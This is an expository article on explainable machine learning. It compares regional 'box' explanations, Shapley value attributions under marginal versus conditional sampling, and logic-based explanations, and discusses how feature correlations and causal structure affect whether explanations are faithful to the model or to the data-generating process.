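# Feature correlations, causal structure and the faithfulness of explanations to the data-generating process

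## How an explanation region can include inputs that do not exist

A machine-learning model that scores loan applications or predicts disease takes in features such as age, income and blood pressure and returns a number or a class. Many such models are too complicated for anyone to see why a given input led to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that treat the model as a black box. These methods change the input, record what happens to the output, and summarize the pattern. Most of them change one feature at a time, or several without regard to one another, but real features rarely vary independently. Older people have had longer to save, for example, and larger loans tend to run for more months. An explanation based on independent changes can therefore rest partly on people who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate. Whether that is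 a fault depends on what one wants to explain.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a 22-year-old woman who asks a bank for €4,000 to buy a car. A model trained on German credit data rates her a moderate risk, and the bank turns her down. To explain the rating, Dandl and colleagues search for the largest "box" around her. A box sets a range of values for each feature, and the rating must stay moderate for any combination of values within those ranges.

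| Feature | Applicant | Box (all features may change together) | One feature changed alone | Full range in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | female, male | female, male | female, male |
| Savings | little | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich | little, moderate, rich |
| Purpose | car | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others | car, radio/TV, furniture, others |
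| Age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 | 19–75 |
| Job | skilled | skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled | unskilled, skilled, highly skilled |
| Housing | rent | rent | own, free, rent | own, free, rent |
| Checking account | moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate | little, moderate, rich |
| Amount (€) | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 | 276–18,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 | 6–72 |

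The box summarises many "even if" statements, called semi-factuals in the literature. Even if she had moderate savings and a highly skilled job, the model would still rate her a moderate risk. This helps her understand why she is not in the low-risk class, but only if she already knows that banks favour applicants with savings and skilled jobs. Even if her checking balance dropped to "little", she would still be a moderate risk, so she has some margin before the high-risk class. The explanation covers every combination in the box, about 4.3 million when counted in whole years, months and euros.

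Some of the 4.3 million inputs are odd. One is a 19-year-old in a highly skilled job, with rich savings and little in the checking account, who wants to borrow €5,389 for a television. Each value is unremarkable on its own, but the bank may never meet an applicant who combines them, since a 19-year-old has had little time to qualify for highly skilled work, and a person with that much saved has little reason to borrow for a TV. The search for the box doesn't take into account whether such a person exists.

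The age row shows a second effect of changing everything at once. If only her age changed, it could rise to 75 and she would stay in the moderate class, but the box only allows ages up to 22. The prediction has to stay the same for every combination of values in the box, so if the search worked correctly, some combination with a higher age must change it. The table does not show whether that combination describes a realistic applicant.

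### Coverage, precision, and what a box cannot express

Formally, a box over $p$ features is a product

$$B = B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_p,$$

where $B_j$ is an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ if feature $j$ is numeric and a set of allowed values if it is categorical. An input $x$ lies in $B$ exactly when each $x_j$ lies in its own $B_j$. Write $\hat f$ for the model and $Y'$ for the range of predictions that count as "the same". In the loan example $Y'$ might be a predicted probability of default between 0.3 and 0.6. Two numbers then describe the box:

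$$\text{coverage}(B) = P(x \in B), \qquad \text{precision}(B) = P(\hat f(x) \in Y' \mid x \in B).$$

In practice one estimates both by counting over $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\widehat{\text{coverage}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{I}(x_i \in B), \qquad \widehat{\text{precision}}(B) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(x_i \in B \text{ and } \hat f(x_i) \in Y')}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(x_i \in B)}.$$

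If 40 of 1,000 records fall in a box and 38 of those 40 keep the prediction, coverage is 4% and precision is 95%. Dandl and colleagues look for the box with the largest coverage among those that contain the applicant and have 100% precision.

Both numbers depend on the choice of $P$. If the inputs are the bank's past applicants, a corner of the box where no applicant ever fell contributes nothing to either number. If they are artificial inputs drawn evenly from the ranges, that corner counts in proportion to its size. The same formulas can therefore give different results for the same box.

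Membership in a product of intervals, or box, depends on each feature separately, so swapping features between any two inputs in the box produces inputs that are also in it. For example, a box that contains a highly skilled 22-year-old and a skilled 19-year-old must also contain a highly skilled 19-year-old. No choice of endpoints can include the first two people and exclude the third. If age and skill depend on each other in the world, the box cannot represent that dependence.

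How much of a box is empty as a result? Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation $\rho$, and take the box from −2 to 2 on each axis, which has area 16. The smallest region that holds 95% of the data is an ellipse of area

$$5.99\,\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

where 5.99 is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. At zero correlation this is a circle of area 18.8, and only slivers at the corners of the box stick out of it. At a correlation of 0.9 the ellipse has shrunk to about 8.2, and at 0.99 to about 2.7. Simple division already puts 49% and 83% of the box outside the ellipse. The true shares are a bit higher, about 56% and 85%, because the tips of the ellipse poke out through two corners of the box. So at least half of the box, and then five sixths of it, is territory where hardly any data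 fall.

The problem gets worse with more features. With three independent pairs of this kind, each with correlation 0.9, less than 9% of the six-dimensional box has every pair inside its own ellipse. Coverage counted over real data does not show this. In the two-feature case, the box contains more than 90% of the data at either correlation, so its coverage is high even though most of its area is empty.

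One could use a more flexible shape. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds its regions with a quadratic formula, $x^\top W x + v^\top x + b \le 0$. The off-diagonal entries of $W$ weight the products of pairs of features, which lets the region tilt. On a tilted elliptical cluster, the quadratic region fitted well, while boxes and spheres fitted badly. On two real datasets, one of them German credit data, it also did best overall on a score that rewards a region when inputs inside it give the target output and inputs outside it do not. But tilted regions are harder to read. Dandl and colleagues considered ellipsoids and decided against them, because a reader can take in a list of ranges but not a tilted surface in nine dimensions. A tilted region also need not follow the real-world dependence between features. The 2026 method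 treats the trained model as the causal system under study and does not try to recover the mechanisms behind the data.

### Implausible inputs and impossible ones

The corner of the normal box at (2, −2) is technically possible, since a normal distribution gives every point some density. But at correlation 0.9, the density there is lower than at (2, 2) by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶. Inputs like this are implausible, meaning that they could occur but in practice do not, while other inputs are impossible because a rule forbids them.

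Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, found both loose and strict dependencies between features while explaining a model that estimates household income to help direct social programs. Household size and number of bedrooms are loosely related, and their joint distribution is unknown. Other features follow strict rules. A survey tells minors to skip the questions on work, so a child with answers in that section contradicts the questionnaire. A category recoded as a row of zeros and ones must contain exactly one 1, so changing a single entry makes the row invalid. When the team varied one feature at a time, they got unrealistic inputs, such as ten-year-olds with graduate degrees.

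A written rule can exclude impossible inputs without any statistics, but excluding implausible ones requires estimating how the features are distributed and choosing a threshold for rarity.

### The process behind the data, and two ways to be faithful

What the world can produce depends on the data-generating process, the real-world mechanism that produces the features and the outcome. For loans, this process covers how people come to have their ages, jobs, savings and debts, and how some of them then fail to repay. The model is separate, a formula fitted to records the process produced. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses "phenomenon" in much the same sense, to mean a real-world process with a joint distribution that the data come from.

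*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) defines the data-generating process more narrowly, as the true relationship between outcome and features, $y \sim F(X) + \epsilon(X)$, where $\epsilon$ is irreducible error. This definition covers who repays, given their features, but not how those features arise, so it can't be used to determine whether the 19-year-old with the television exists. We therefore need the broader definition here.

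An explanation can be faithful to the model or to the data. It is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how the output responds to the inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur. It is faithful to the data if it correctly describes the model or the outcome over inputs that the data-generating process produces. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application.

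A simulation by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, shows the gap clearly. They generated 20 features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained a model on a small sample. The model overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in the sample. One importance measure, based on the model's output, identified several features that the model relied on for its predictions. Another, based on how much shuffling a feature increases the error on fresh data, showed all 20 to be irrelevant. Both results were correct, because the model relied on features that carried no information about the outcome.

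Whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the data depends on its purpose. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditors, who may check a model against legal or ethical norms, from scientists, who want to use it to learn about the world. An auditor may well care how the model behaves on unrealistic combinations of features, but those results describe nothing that a scientist wants to study. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for measuring feature importance, adds the learning algorithm as an intermediate target, since retraining on a new sample can produce a model that relies on different features. Careful sampling alone does not make an explanation faithful to the data. Molnar and colleagues point out that an interpretation can only be as good as the model it explains, so a model that fits the process poorly will mislead the scientist even on realistic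 inputs.

The loan box is designed to describe the model. Dandl and colleagues state that they want regions faithful to the model and not to the data-generating process, which is why they allow artificial inputs drawn evenly from the ranges. By that standard, the statement about the 19-year-old is true, and it is useful to someone testing the model. It means much less when told to the applicant as a fact about people like her.

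### Seeing a value and setting it

To account for the dependence between features, one can let a feature affect the others in two ways, which give different answers.

The standard illustration of the difference between conditioning and intervening is a disease and its symptom. Learning that a patient has the symptom, which is conditioning, makes the disease more probable. Removing the symptom, say with a painkiller, is intervening, and it leaves the disease unchanged. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes the two operations as $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$ and $P(Y = y \mid do(X = x))$, where $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to the value $x$ from outside. He argues that whether curing one would cure the other cannot be determined from data on how often disease and symptom occur together, however much there is. Answering that question requires a causal assumption, which observation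 alone cannot test.

A structural causal model is a way to write such assumptions down. It has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, leaving out the noise:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

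A cook connects the gas to a grill, turns the knob to 3 (high), presses the igniter and puts the meat on. The gas level and the flame are both 3, and the meat comes out well done, which is also a 3. Intervening on the flame means replacing its equation with Flame = 1, as if someone had lit a small fire in the grill by other means. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention changes a variable's effects and not its causes. Someone who only observed a low flame, and knew the igniter had been pressed, would instead infer that the gas was low.

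Back to the loan. Suppose, purely for illustration, that age influences what job a person has, and that the job influences savings. There are now three things "even if you had a highly skilled job" could mean:

- Change the job entry on the application form and leave the rest as it is. She is still 22 with little in savings.
- Look at applicants who have highly skilled jobs. They have more savings than she does, and they are also older.
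- Intervene on her job in the causal model. Her savings grow and her age stays at 22.

The model can return a different prediction for each. Much of the literature on Shapley values calls the form-editing version "interventional", which is confusing because it intervenes on the model's inputs, with every link between features cut, and not on the world that the features describe. "Marginal sampling" is a better name, and it leaves "interventional" for causal interventions. Marginal sampling draws the features that are not fixed from their overall distribution, regardless of the values of the fixed ones. Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given those values.

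### Shapley values and the two-feature example

Boxes are one kind of explanation. Another, with a much longer record of argument over these same choices, gives each feature a score for its share in a prediction. The scores come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, note how much the expected prediction moves as each appears, and average over all orders:

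$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right].$$

Here $R$ runs over the $p!$ possible orders of the $p$ features, $S^R$ is the set of features revealed before feature $i$ in order $R$, and the value function $v$ assigns a predicted value to a set of known features.

The model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, which *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also uses as a test case, returns 3 for the input (1, 1). If the two features are independent with mean 0, the expected prediction is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only one is known, and 3 when both are. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets 1 and the other gets 2, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, averaged over the two orders. The two values add up to 3, the difference between the model's prediction and the expected prediction with neither feature known.

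The formula itself is not in dispute. What people argue about is $v$. A trained model needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what to put in for the ones not yet revealed. Chen and colleagues set out the two main options, which in the present terms are

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \quad \text{(conditional sampling)}$$

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \quad \text{(marginal sampling)}$$

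where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the features outside $S$, drawn from their overall distribution. With independent features the two agree. With dependent ones they part, and each has a known awkwardness. Marginal sampling can evaluate the model on impossible inputs, while conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

Suppose a model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2, so $f(x) = x_1$. The two features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and the input to explain has both equal to 2. This is an ordinary input that lies inside the 95% ellipse. The formula needs four values of $v$, and three are undisputed: 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only feature 1 is known, and 2 when both are known. The disagreement is about the value when only feature 2 is known, because the model does not use feature 2, but feature 2 is informative about feature 1.

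A correlation of 0.9 between the two features is consistent with feature 1 causing feature 2, feature 2 causing feature 1, or something else causing both. Which of these is true matters when $v$ is meant to reflect what would happen if feature 2 were set to 2 from outside, but it makes no difference to conditional sampling.

### Three positions

Dandl and colleagues list "the consideration of feature correlations or causal relations" as one direction for further work on their boxes. Considering these would narrow the search for a region and make the region faithful to the data-generating process.

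The two remedies in that proposal can disagree, as the example of the disease and its symptom shows. Including the original choice, there are three options. The first is to keep changing features independently, on the grounds that the explanation is of the model, including its behavior on odd inputs. The second is to exclude or down-weight implausible inputs, such as the 19-year-old with the television. The third is to use a causal model to decide which features change together, so that a better job also raises the applicant's savings but doesn't change their age.

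## The case for changing features independently

If the goal is to explain a trained model, the correlation between age and savings is a fact about the population rather than the model. An explanation that mixes the two describes neither the model nor the population accurately.

### The inputs as causes of the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) turned this idea into a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's true features, such as her actual job and savings, from the values entered into the model. The two normally match, but only the entered values cause the output, and one can change any of them without changing the rest, just as an applicant can change only the job entry on her form.

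This gives them an answer to the question of what to put in for the features that the Shapley formula has not yet revealed. If someone sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the others as they usually come, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and not the real outcome. The right-hand side is marginal sampling. The only causal knowledge that goes into it is that inputs cause outputs, so nobody needs to know how age, jobs and savings affect one another. The unfixed features also keep their dependence on each other and lose only their link to the fixed ones. With her job fixed, age and savings still come as a pair from one real applicant.

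Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP package in 2017, defined its scores by conditional sampling but used marginal sampling as an approximation because the conditional version was hard to compute. Other researchers then developed better approximations of the conditional scores. Janzing and colleagues replied that marginal sampling had been the right choice from the start and that these changes made the method worse. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that KernelSHAP, one of the package's algorithms, is defined by conditional sampling but computes marginal scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes marginal sampling as the most common choice for SHAP.

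The idea predates the package. In 2016, Datta and colleagues proposed Quantitative Input Influence, a family of measures computed by randomly redrawing a feature and recording how the output changes. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains that breaking the feature's correlations with other features restricts the measurement to the model's explicit use of that feature, excluding its use of correlated ones.

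"Causal" here refers only to how a model's inputs affect its output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that people often misread attribution scores as effects in the world. That reading requires assumptions about the data-generating process that few studies state. Janzing and colleagues don't need those assumptions because their claims are about the model. A high score for savings means only that the number in the savings field affected the rating.

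### The two-feature example under marginal sampling

The model in the two-feature example outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. When only feature 2 is known, marginal sampling draws feature 1 from its overall distribution, which has mean 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Adding feature 1 therefore moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2 whether it comes first or second, and adding feature 2 changes nothing in either order, so the scores are 2 and 0. The calculation doesn't use the correlation between the features, so the scores would be the same if the correlation were 0 or 0.99.

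For any linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ there is a shortcut, which Chen and colleagues give as

$$\phi_j = \beta_j(x_j - \mu_j),$$

with $\mu_j$ the mean of feature $j$. A score is the coefficient times the distance from average. In the example the coefficients are 1 and 0, which gives 2 and 0 at once. Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey records of about 25,000 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Under marginal sampling, body mass index scored zero, although it is correlated with features that the model does use.

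The experiments in favour of marginal sampling provide only limited evidence for it. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations with 3 and 10 features, and also fitted linear models to smartphone motion data, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Marginal scores came closer than conditional ones to $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which they treated as the true value. But marginal sampling returns exactly this value for a linear model when computed without error, so for someone who doubts that it is the right target, the experiments show only how far apart the two methods' answers are.

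Much the same is true of a test by Chen and colleagues on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set the top ones to their average values one after another, up to ten, and tracked the predicted odds of default. The odds fell much faster when the ranking used marginal scores. This was close to guaranteed, because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the logarithm of the odds, so resetting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal score. The test still illustrates that an applicant gains nothing from this lender by changing an entry the model doesn't use. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) accordingly recommends marginal scores to an applicant who wants to know which features directly raise the chance of a loan.

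### The argument from axioms

People often defend Shapley values by citing a theorem that they are the only way to share winnings that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the theorem is about the value function $v$ and doesn't specify how to build $v$ from the model $f$. Supporters of several incompatible scores can therefore all cite it.

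Applied to the model, the Dummy condition requires that a feature get a score of zero if changing it never changes the output. Conditional sampling can break this condition. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Nearly always, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Because $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$, conditional sampling splits the difference of 22.5 equally between the two features, and $x$ gets 11.25. If $x$ were a protected attribute that a bank had deliberately kept out of its model, an auditor who saw that score would accuse the bank of using it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used three of ten features, but conditional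 sampling also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

Their remedy is to impose the conditions on $f$ directly. They start from a method that replaces every unrevealed feature with its value in one chosen reference input, the baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

They prove that, apart from minor technical conditions, this is the only method that satisfies all of the following for every model, input and baseline:

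- Dummy, as above.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles in the model, with equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.
- Affine scale invariance: switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no score.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature never lowers its score.

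Marginal sampling averages the scores over baselines drawn at random from the data. The averaged scores still satisfy Dummy, Linearity and Demand monotonicity, but they satisfy Symmetry only if the data are also symmetric in the two features.

This argument for marginal sampling has merit, but it is not conclusive. The uniqueness result holds for a single baseline, which someone still has to choose. For example, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, which makes sense if she wants to know what she could change. The case against conditional sampling also rests mostly on the Dummy axiom, so a person who wants to credit informative features that the model doesn't use will reject that axiom. Chen and colleagues reject it for biologists who are looking for the genes behind a disease.

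The two papers also disagree about symmetry. Let the model be $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each equals 1 or 2. Feature 1 equals 2 with probability $p$, and feature 2 equals 2 with probability $q$. At the input (2, 2) the scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ unless $p = q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure, because the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues answer that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction, which seems right if the question is why this prediction differs from the average one. Either way, a feature's score under marginal sampling depends on how common its value is in the data.

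Some versions go further and draw every unrevealed feature separately, so age and savings no longer come from the same applicant. This can change the results. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal chance. Its average prediction is 0.5 over real pairs and 0.25 over separately drawn ones. In a user study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this version the clearest of those they saw, even though it produces more impossible combinations than ordinary marginal sampling.

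### The same property in boxes

A box has no scores, but it can still reveal which features the model uses. Dandl and colleagues prove two theorems about this.

A box is maximal if widening any of its ranges would let in an input with a different prediction. Their first theorem is that a maximal box with 100% precision spans the full range of every feature that the model ignores. If the box covered only part of such a feature's range, each input just beyond the edge would match an input inside the box on every other feature, so the model would give both the same prediction. The box could then be widened without letting in a different prediction, so it would not be maximal.

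The second theorem is about locally relevant features. A feature is locally relevant if at least one other value of it would change the applicant's rating, with the rest of her record unchanged. A box with 100% precision must exclude part of the range of any such feature, because a box spanning the whole range would contain the altered record, which has a different rating.

We can apply the theorems in reverse to the loan applicant from the previous section. Her box covers every observed value of sex, savings and purpose. If its precision is 100%, no change to any one of these alone would move her out of the moderate class. Changing only her age, job or housing would not alter her rating either, yet the box restricts all three. If the box is maximal, the model does use these three features, but they matter only in combination with other changes.

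Both proofs rely on artificial inputs. The twin and the altered record may not resemble any real person, and if precision counted only past applicants, it might include neither. The two-feature model shows the problem with excluding such inputs. If predictions between 1.5 and 2.5 count as the same and both features range from −3 to 3, the largest box covers 1.5 to 2.5 on feature 1 and the full range of feature 2, which is correct because the model ignores feature 2. Most of that box is implausible, since feature 2 averages 1.8 when feature 1 is 2 and is rarely more than 1 away from that average. But trimming the box to the plausible part would restrict feature 2, and a reader would take the restriction as a sign that the model uses that feature.

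### How the search works

Finding the largest box is computationally hard (NP-hard), so Dandl and colleagues use approximate searches. They first narrow the space by starting from the applicant and varying one feature at a time along a grid until the prediction leaves the permitted range. The stopping points form what they call the largest local box, which corresponds to the column of single-feature changes in the loan table. Any fully precise box around the applicant must lie inside it, because a box that reached further would contain one of the single-feature changes that failed.

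They then adapt three existing methods to search within it:

- MaxBox starts from the largest local box and picks a sampled input with the wrong prediction. It tries each way of moving one side of the box to shut that input out, which gives several smaller boxes, and repeats the process on those. It drops any candidate that can no longer beat the best clean box so far.
- PRIM also works from the top down but shaves off thin slices, typically the outermost 5% of the data on one feature, choosing the slice whose removal raises precision most. When only correct predictions remain, it tries to paste slices back on.
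- MAIRE works from the bottom up. It begins with a tiny box around the applicant and grows it by gradient-based optimisation, and they keep the largest box without a wrong prediction.

Each method uses only a finite set of inputs, so it can miss regions of a box where the predictions are wrong. A post-processing step therefore draws more inputs, removes slices found to contain wrong predictions, and adds neighbouring slices that pass a check on 100 new samples.

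The inputs for the search can come from the training data, but few records may lie close to any one applicant. This is another reason to draw inputs evenly from the largest local box, as Dandl and colleagues allow.

They compared the options on six public datasets with between 315 and 1,473 rows. They trained four models on each dataset (a random forest, a linear or logistic model, a small neural network and a model that was itself a box) and explained five held-out cases per model, for 120 predictions in total. The comparison also included Anchors, an older method that by default either fixes a feature at its current value or frees it completely. When the searches used training data, MaxBox was the most precise. PRIM found the largest boxes on average, but those boxes included sampled inputs with the wrong prediction.

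Switching to uniform samples slightly improved the boxes' coverage, precision and maximality when the team judged them on fresh uniform samples, but not when it judged them on the training data. It also raised the average number of inputs to evaluate about ninefold, from 184 to 1,621. The shares of boxes that were maximal when judged on uniform samples were as follows:

| Method | Search on training data | Search on uniform samples | Training data, then post-processing |
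|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 6% | 24% | 41% |
| PRIM | 18% | 25% | 39% |
| MAIRE | 4% | 11% | 41% |
| Anchors | 16% | 18% | 40% |

Only 6% of the MaxBox boxes were maximal when tested against the model, although 60% of the same boxes were maximal when judged on the training data. Post-processing helped far more than uniform sampling did, but it required about 57,000 extra model calls per box, and more than half of the boxes still failed the test. The first theorem does not guarantee anything about those boxes, and a narrow range may only reflect where the search stopped.

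### Guarantees that need no data distribution

The second theorem needs 100% precision, which no finite sample can certify. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, settle for a bit less and attach a statistical guarantee to it. Their starting point is the surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that imitates a complicated one near a given input. The question is how far from that input one can trust the imitation. They look for the largest box in which the surrogate $g$ stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the model $f$, and define

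$$\text{purity}(B) = P_{x \sim U(B)}\big(|f(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon\big),$$

where $U(B)$ is the uniform distribution over the box. Purity is thus a share of volume. The definition uses no data distribution at all, only a minimum and maximum for each feature. Without those limits, a box could stretch to infinity along any irrelevant feature, as the first theorem would lead one to expect.

In a single test, 459 random inputs from the box must all pass to certify 99% purity with 99% confidence, because they would all pass less than 1% of the time if the purity were lower. The search runs many such tests, so each one is stricter to keep the total risk of error below 1%.

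Havasi and colleagues also prove that, with $D$ features, finding a box within a fixed factor of the largest one's volume can take on the order of $\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$ model calls. Their proof uses one surrogate-and-model pair and a large family of near-copies. Each copy has a larger faithful box than the original but differs from it only in one corner of the space, where a particular half of the features take high values. There is one corner for each way of choosing half of the features, and a model call lands in at most one of them, so it can rule out at most one copy. For 10 features there are 252 corners, and for 30 features about 155 million. This is a worst case, and real models may need fewer calls.

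Their algorithm finds a good box for each feature alone, merges these into boxes for pairs and larger groups, and uses the smaller boxes to limit each new search. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, it needed roughly 245,000 model calls, while a simpler method that expands one side at a time needed 1.7 million. The algorithm's boxes were also many orders of magnitude larger.

One experiment tests the property that the theorems describe. It compared a surrogate that gave a feature zero weight with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that relied on it. On all five datasets, the boxes were long along that feature for the first model and much shorter for the second, so they revealed that the zero weight was wrong for the second model. However, the researchers chose inputs near the decision boundary where the surrogate was clearly wrong about the second model, so the experiment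 doesn't show how often a box would reveal a subtler error.

### Odd inputs do arrive

The position is most persuasive in auditing. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature's true value from the value plugged into the model, and in a working system the two can and do differ. A clerk enters the savings in the wrong column, or an applicant lies about her job. No child in the income survey should have answers in the section on work, but a careless interviewer can put them there, and the model will still return an estimate. Populations also change, and a combination absent from last year's data may be ordinary next year. Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail after adversarial alterations most people would barely notice. An auditor would learn nothing about any of these cases from an explanation confined to familiar inputs.

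Dandl and colleagues suggest specific warning signs. If the box around a woman excludes men, the model may be treating the sexes differently. If a box of moderate-risk loans includes someone with plenty of money in the checking account who wants to borrow €300, the model is probably inaccurate, whether or not such a person has ever applied. (The reverse inference fails: a box that includes both sexes does not make the model fair.)

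### What the guarantee pays for

The main drawback is that a guarantee over all combinations of feature values may mostly cover inputs that nobody will submit. Kumar and colleagues add that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Even if the output is sensible, two problems remain.

One problem comes from measuring purity by volume. If each of the three feature pairs in the earlier six-dimensional box has a correlation of 0.99, the region where all three pairs fall inside their 95% ellipses holds most of the data but only about 0.3% of the box's volume. A purity of 99% allows failure in 1% of the volume, so a box could pass the test and still be wrong about nearly every real person in it. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments the measured purity was usually around 99.99%, which leaves much less room for this, but the guarantee was only for 99%.

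Odd inputs can also shrink the box for everyone else. Suppose two features have correlation 0.9 and the model changes its prediction only when they differ by more than 3. That happens for about one input in 50 billion, so in practice everyone gets the same prediction. A fully precise box around the average person still has to exclude those inputs, and the best such box is the square from −1.5 to 1.5 on both features. About 18% of real people fall outside it, even though they get the same prediction.

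## Ruling out impossible inputs with known rules

Forbidding very rare inputs is the most direct way to stop them from shrinking a box. If we add a rule to the last example that the two features never differ by more than 3, every permitted input gets the same prediction, so the box can grow until it covers everyone. But someone has to supply the rules and a way of reasoning with them.

Much of the work on such rules comes from researchers who treat explanation as a problem in logic. Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the field to two teams that wanted a rigorous alternative to the informal methods of the time. Researchers in this field translate a trained model into logical formulas and pass these to an automated reasoner such as a SAT solver, which determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. The solver accounts for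 every possible input, so the result is a proof, whereas random tests of a box give only a confidence level. The user needs access to the model itself, not just its outputs, and the model has to be small enough to translate.

### "Why" and "why not" as formulas

Write $\mathbb{F}$ for the feature space, meaning every combination of feature values, and suppose the model $f$ assigns class $c$ to the input $v$. An abductive explanation answers the question "why $c$?". It is a set of features $A$ whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

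$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in A} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow f(x) = c.$$

A contrastive explanation answers "why not some other class?". It is a set of features $C$ that can change the prediction while everything else stays as it is:

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge f(x) \neq c.$$

Both sets must also be minimal, in the sense that no feature in them is dispensable.

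*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with three binary features. The model outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0) it outputs 0. The only abductive explanation is {2, 3}, because when both are 0 the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1. The two contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, because switching either feature to 1 changes the output.

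An abductive explanation is equivalent to a box with 100% precision in which each feature either has a single fixed value or can take any value in its range. The explanation also shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same prediction. Otherwise, one could change the prediction without changing the features that guarantee it.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, brought rules into the "why" definition. They regard a classifier as undefined on inputs that break the rules. If $\varphi(x)$ is true when $x$ obeys all of them, the guarantee becomes

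$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in A} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \big(\varphi(x) \rightarrow f(x) = c\big).$$

An input that breaks a rule makes the part in the outer brackets true automatically, so it can't serve as a counterexample. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, added the matching "why not" definition, in which the altered input has to obey the rules too:

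$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \varphi(x) \wedge f(x) \neq c.$$

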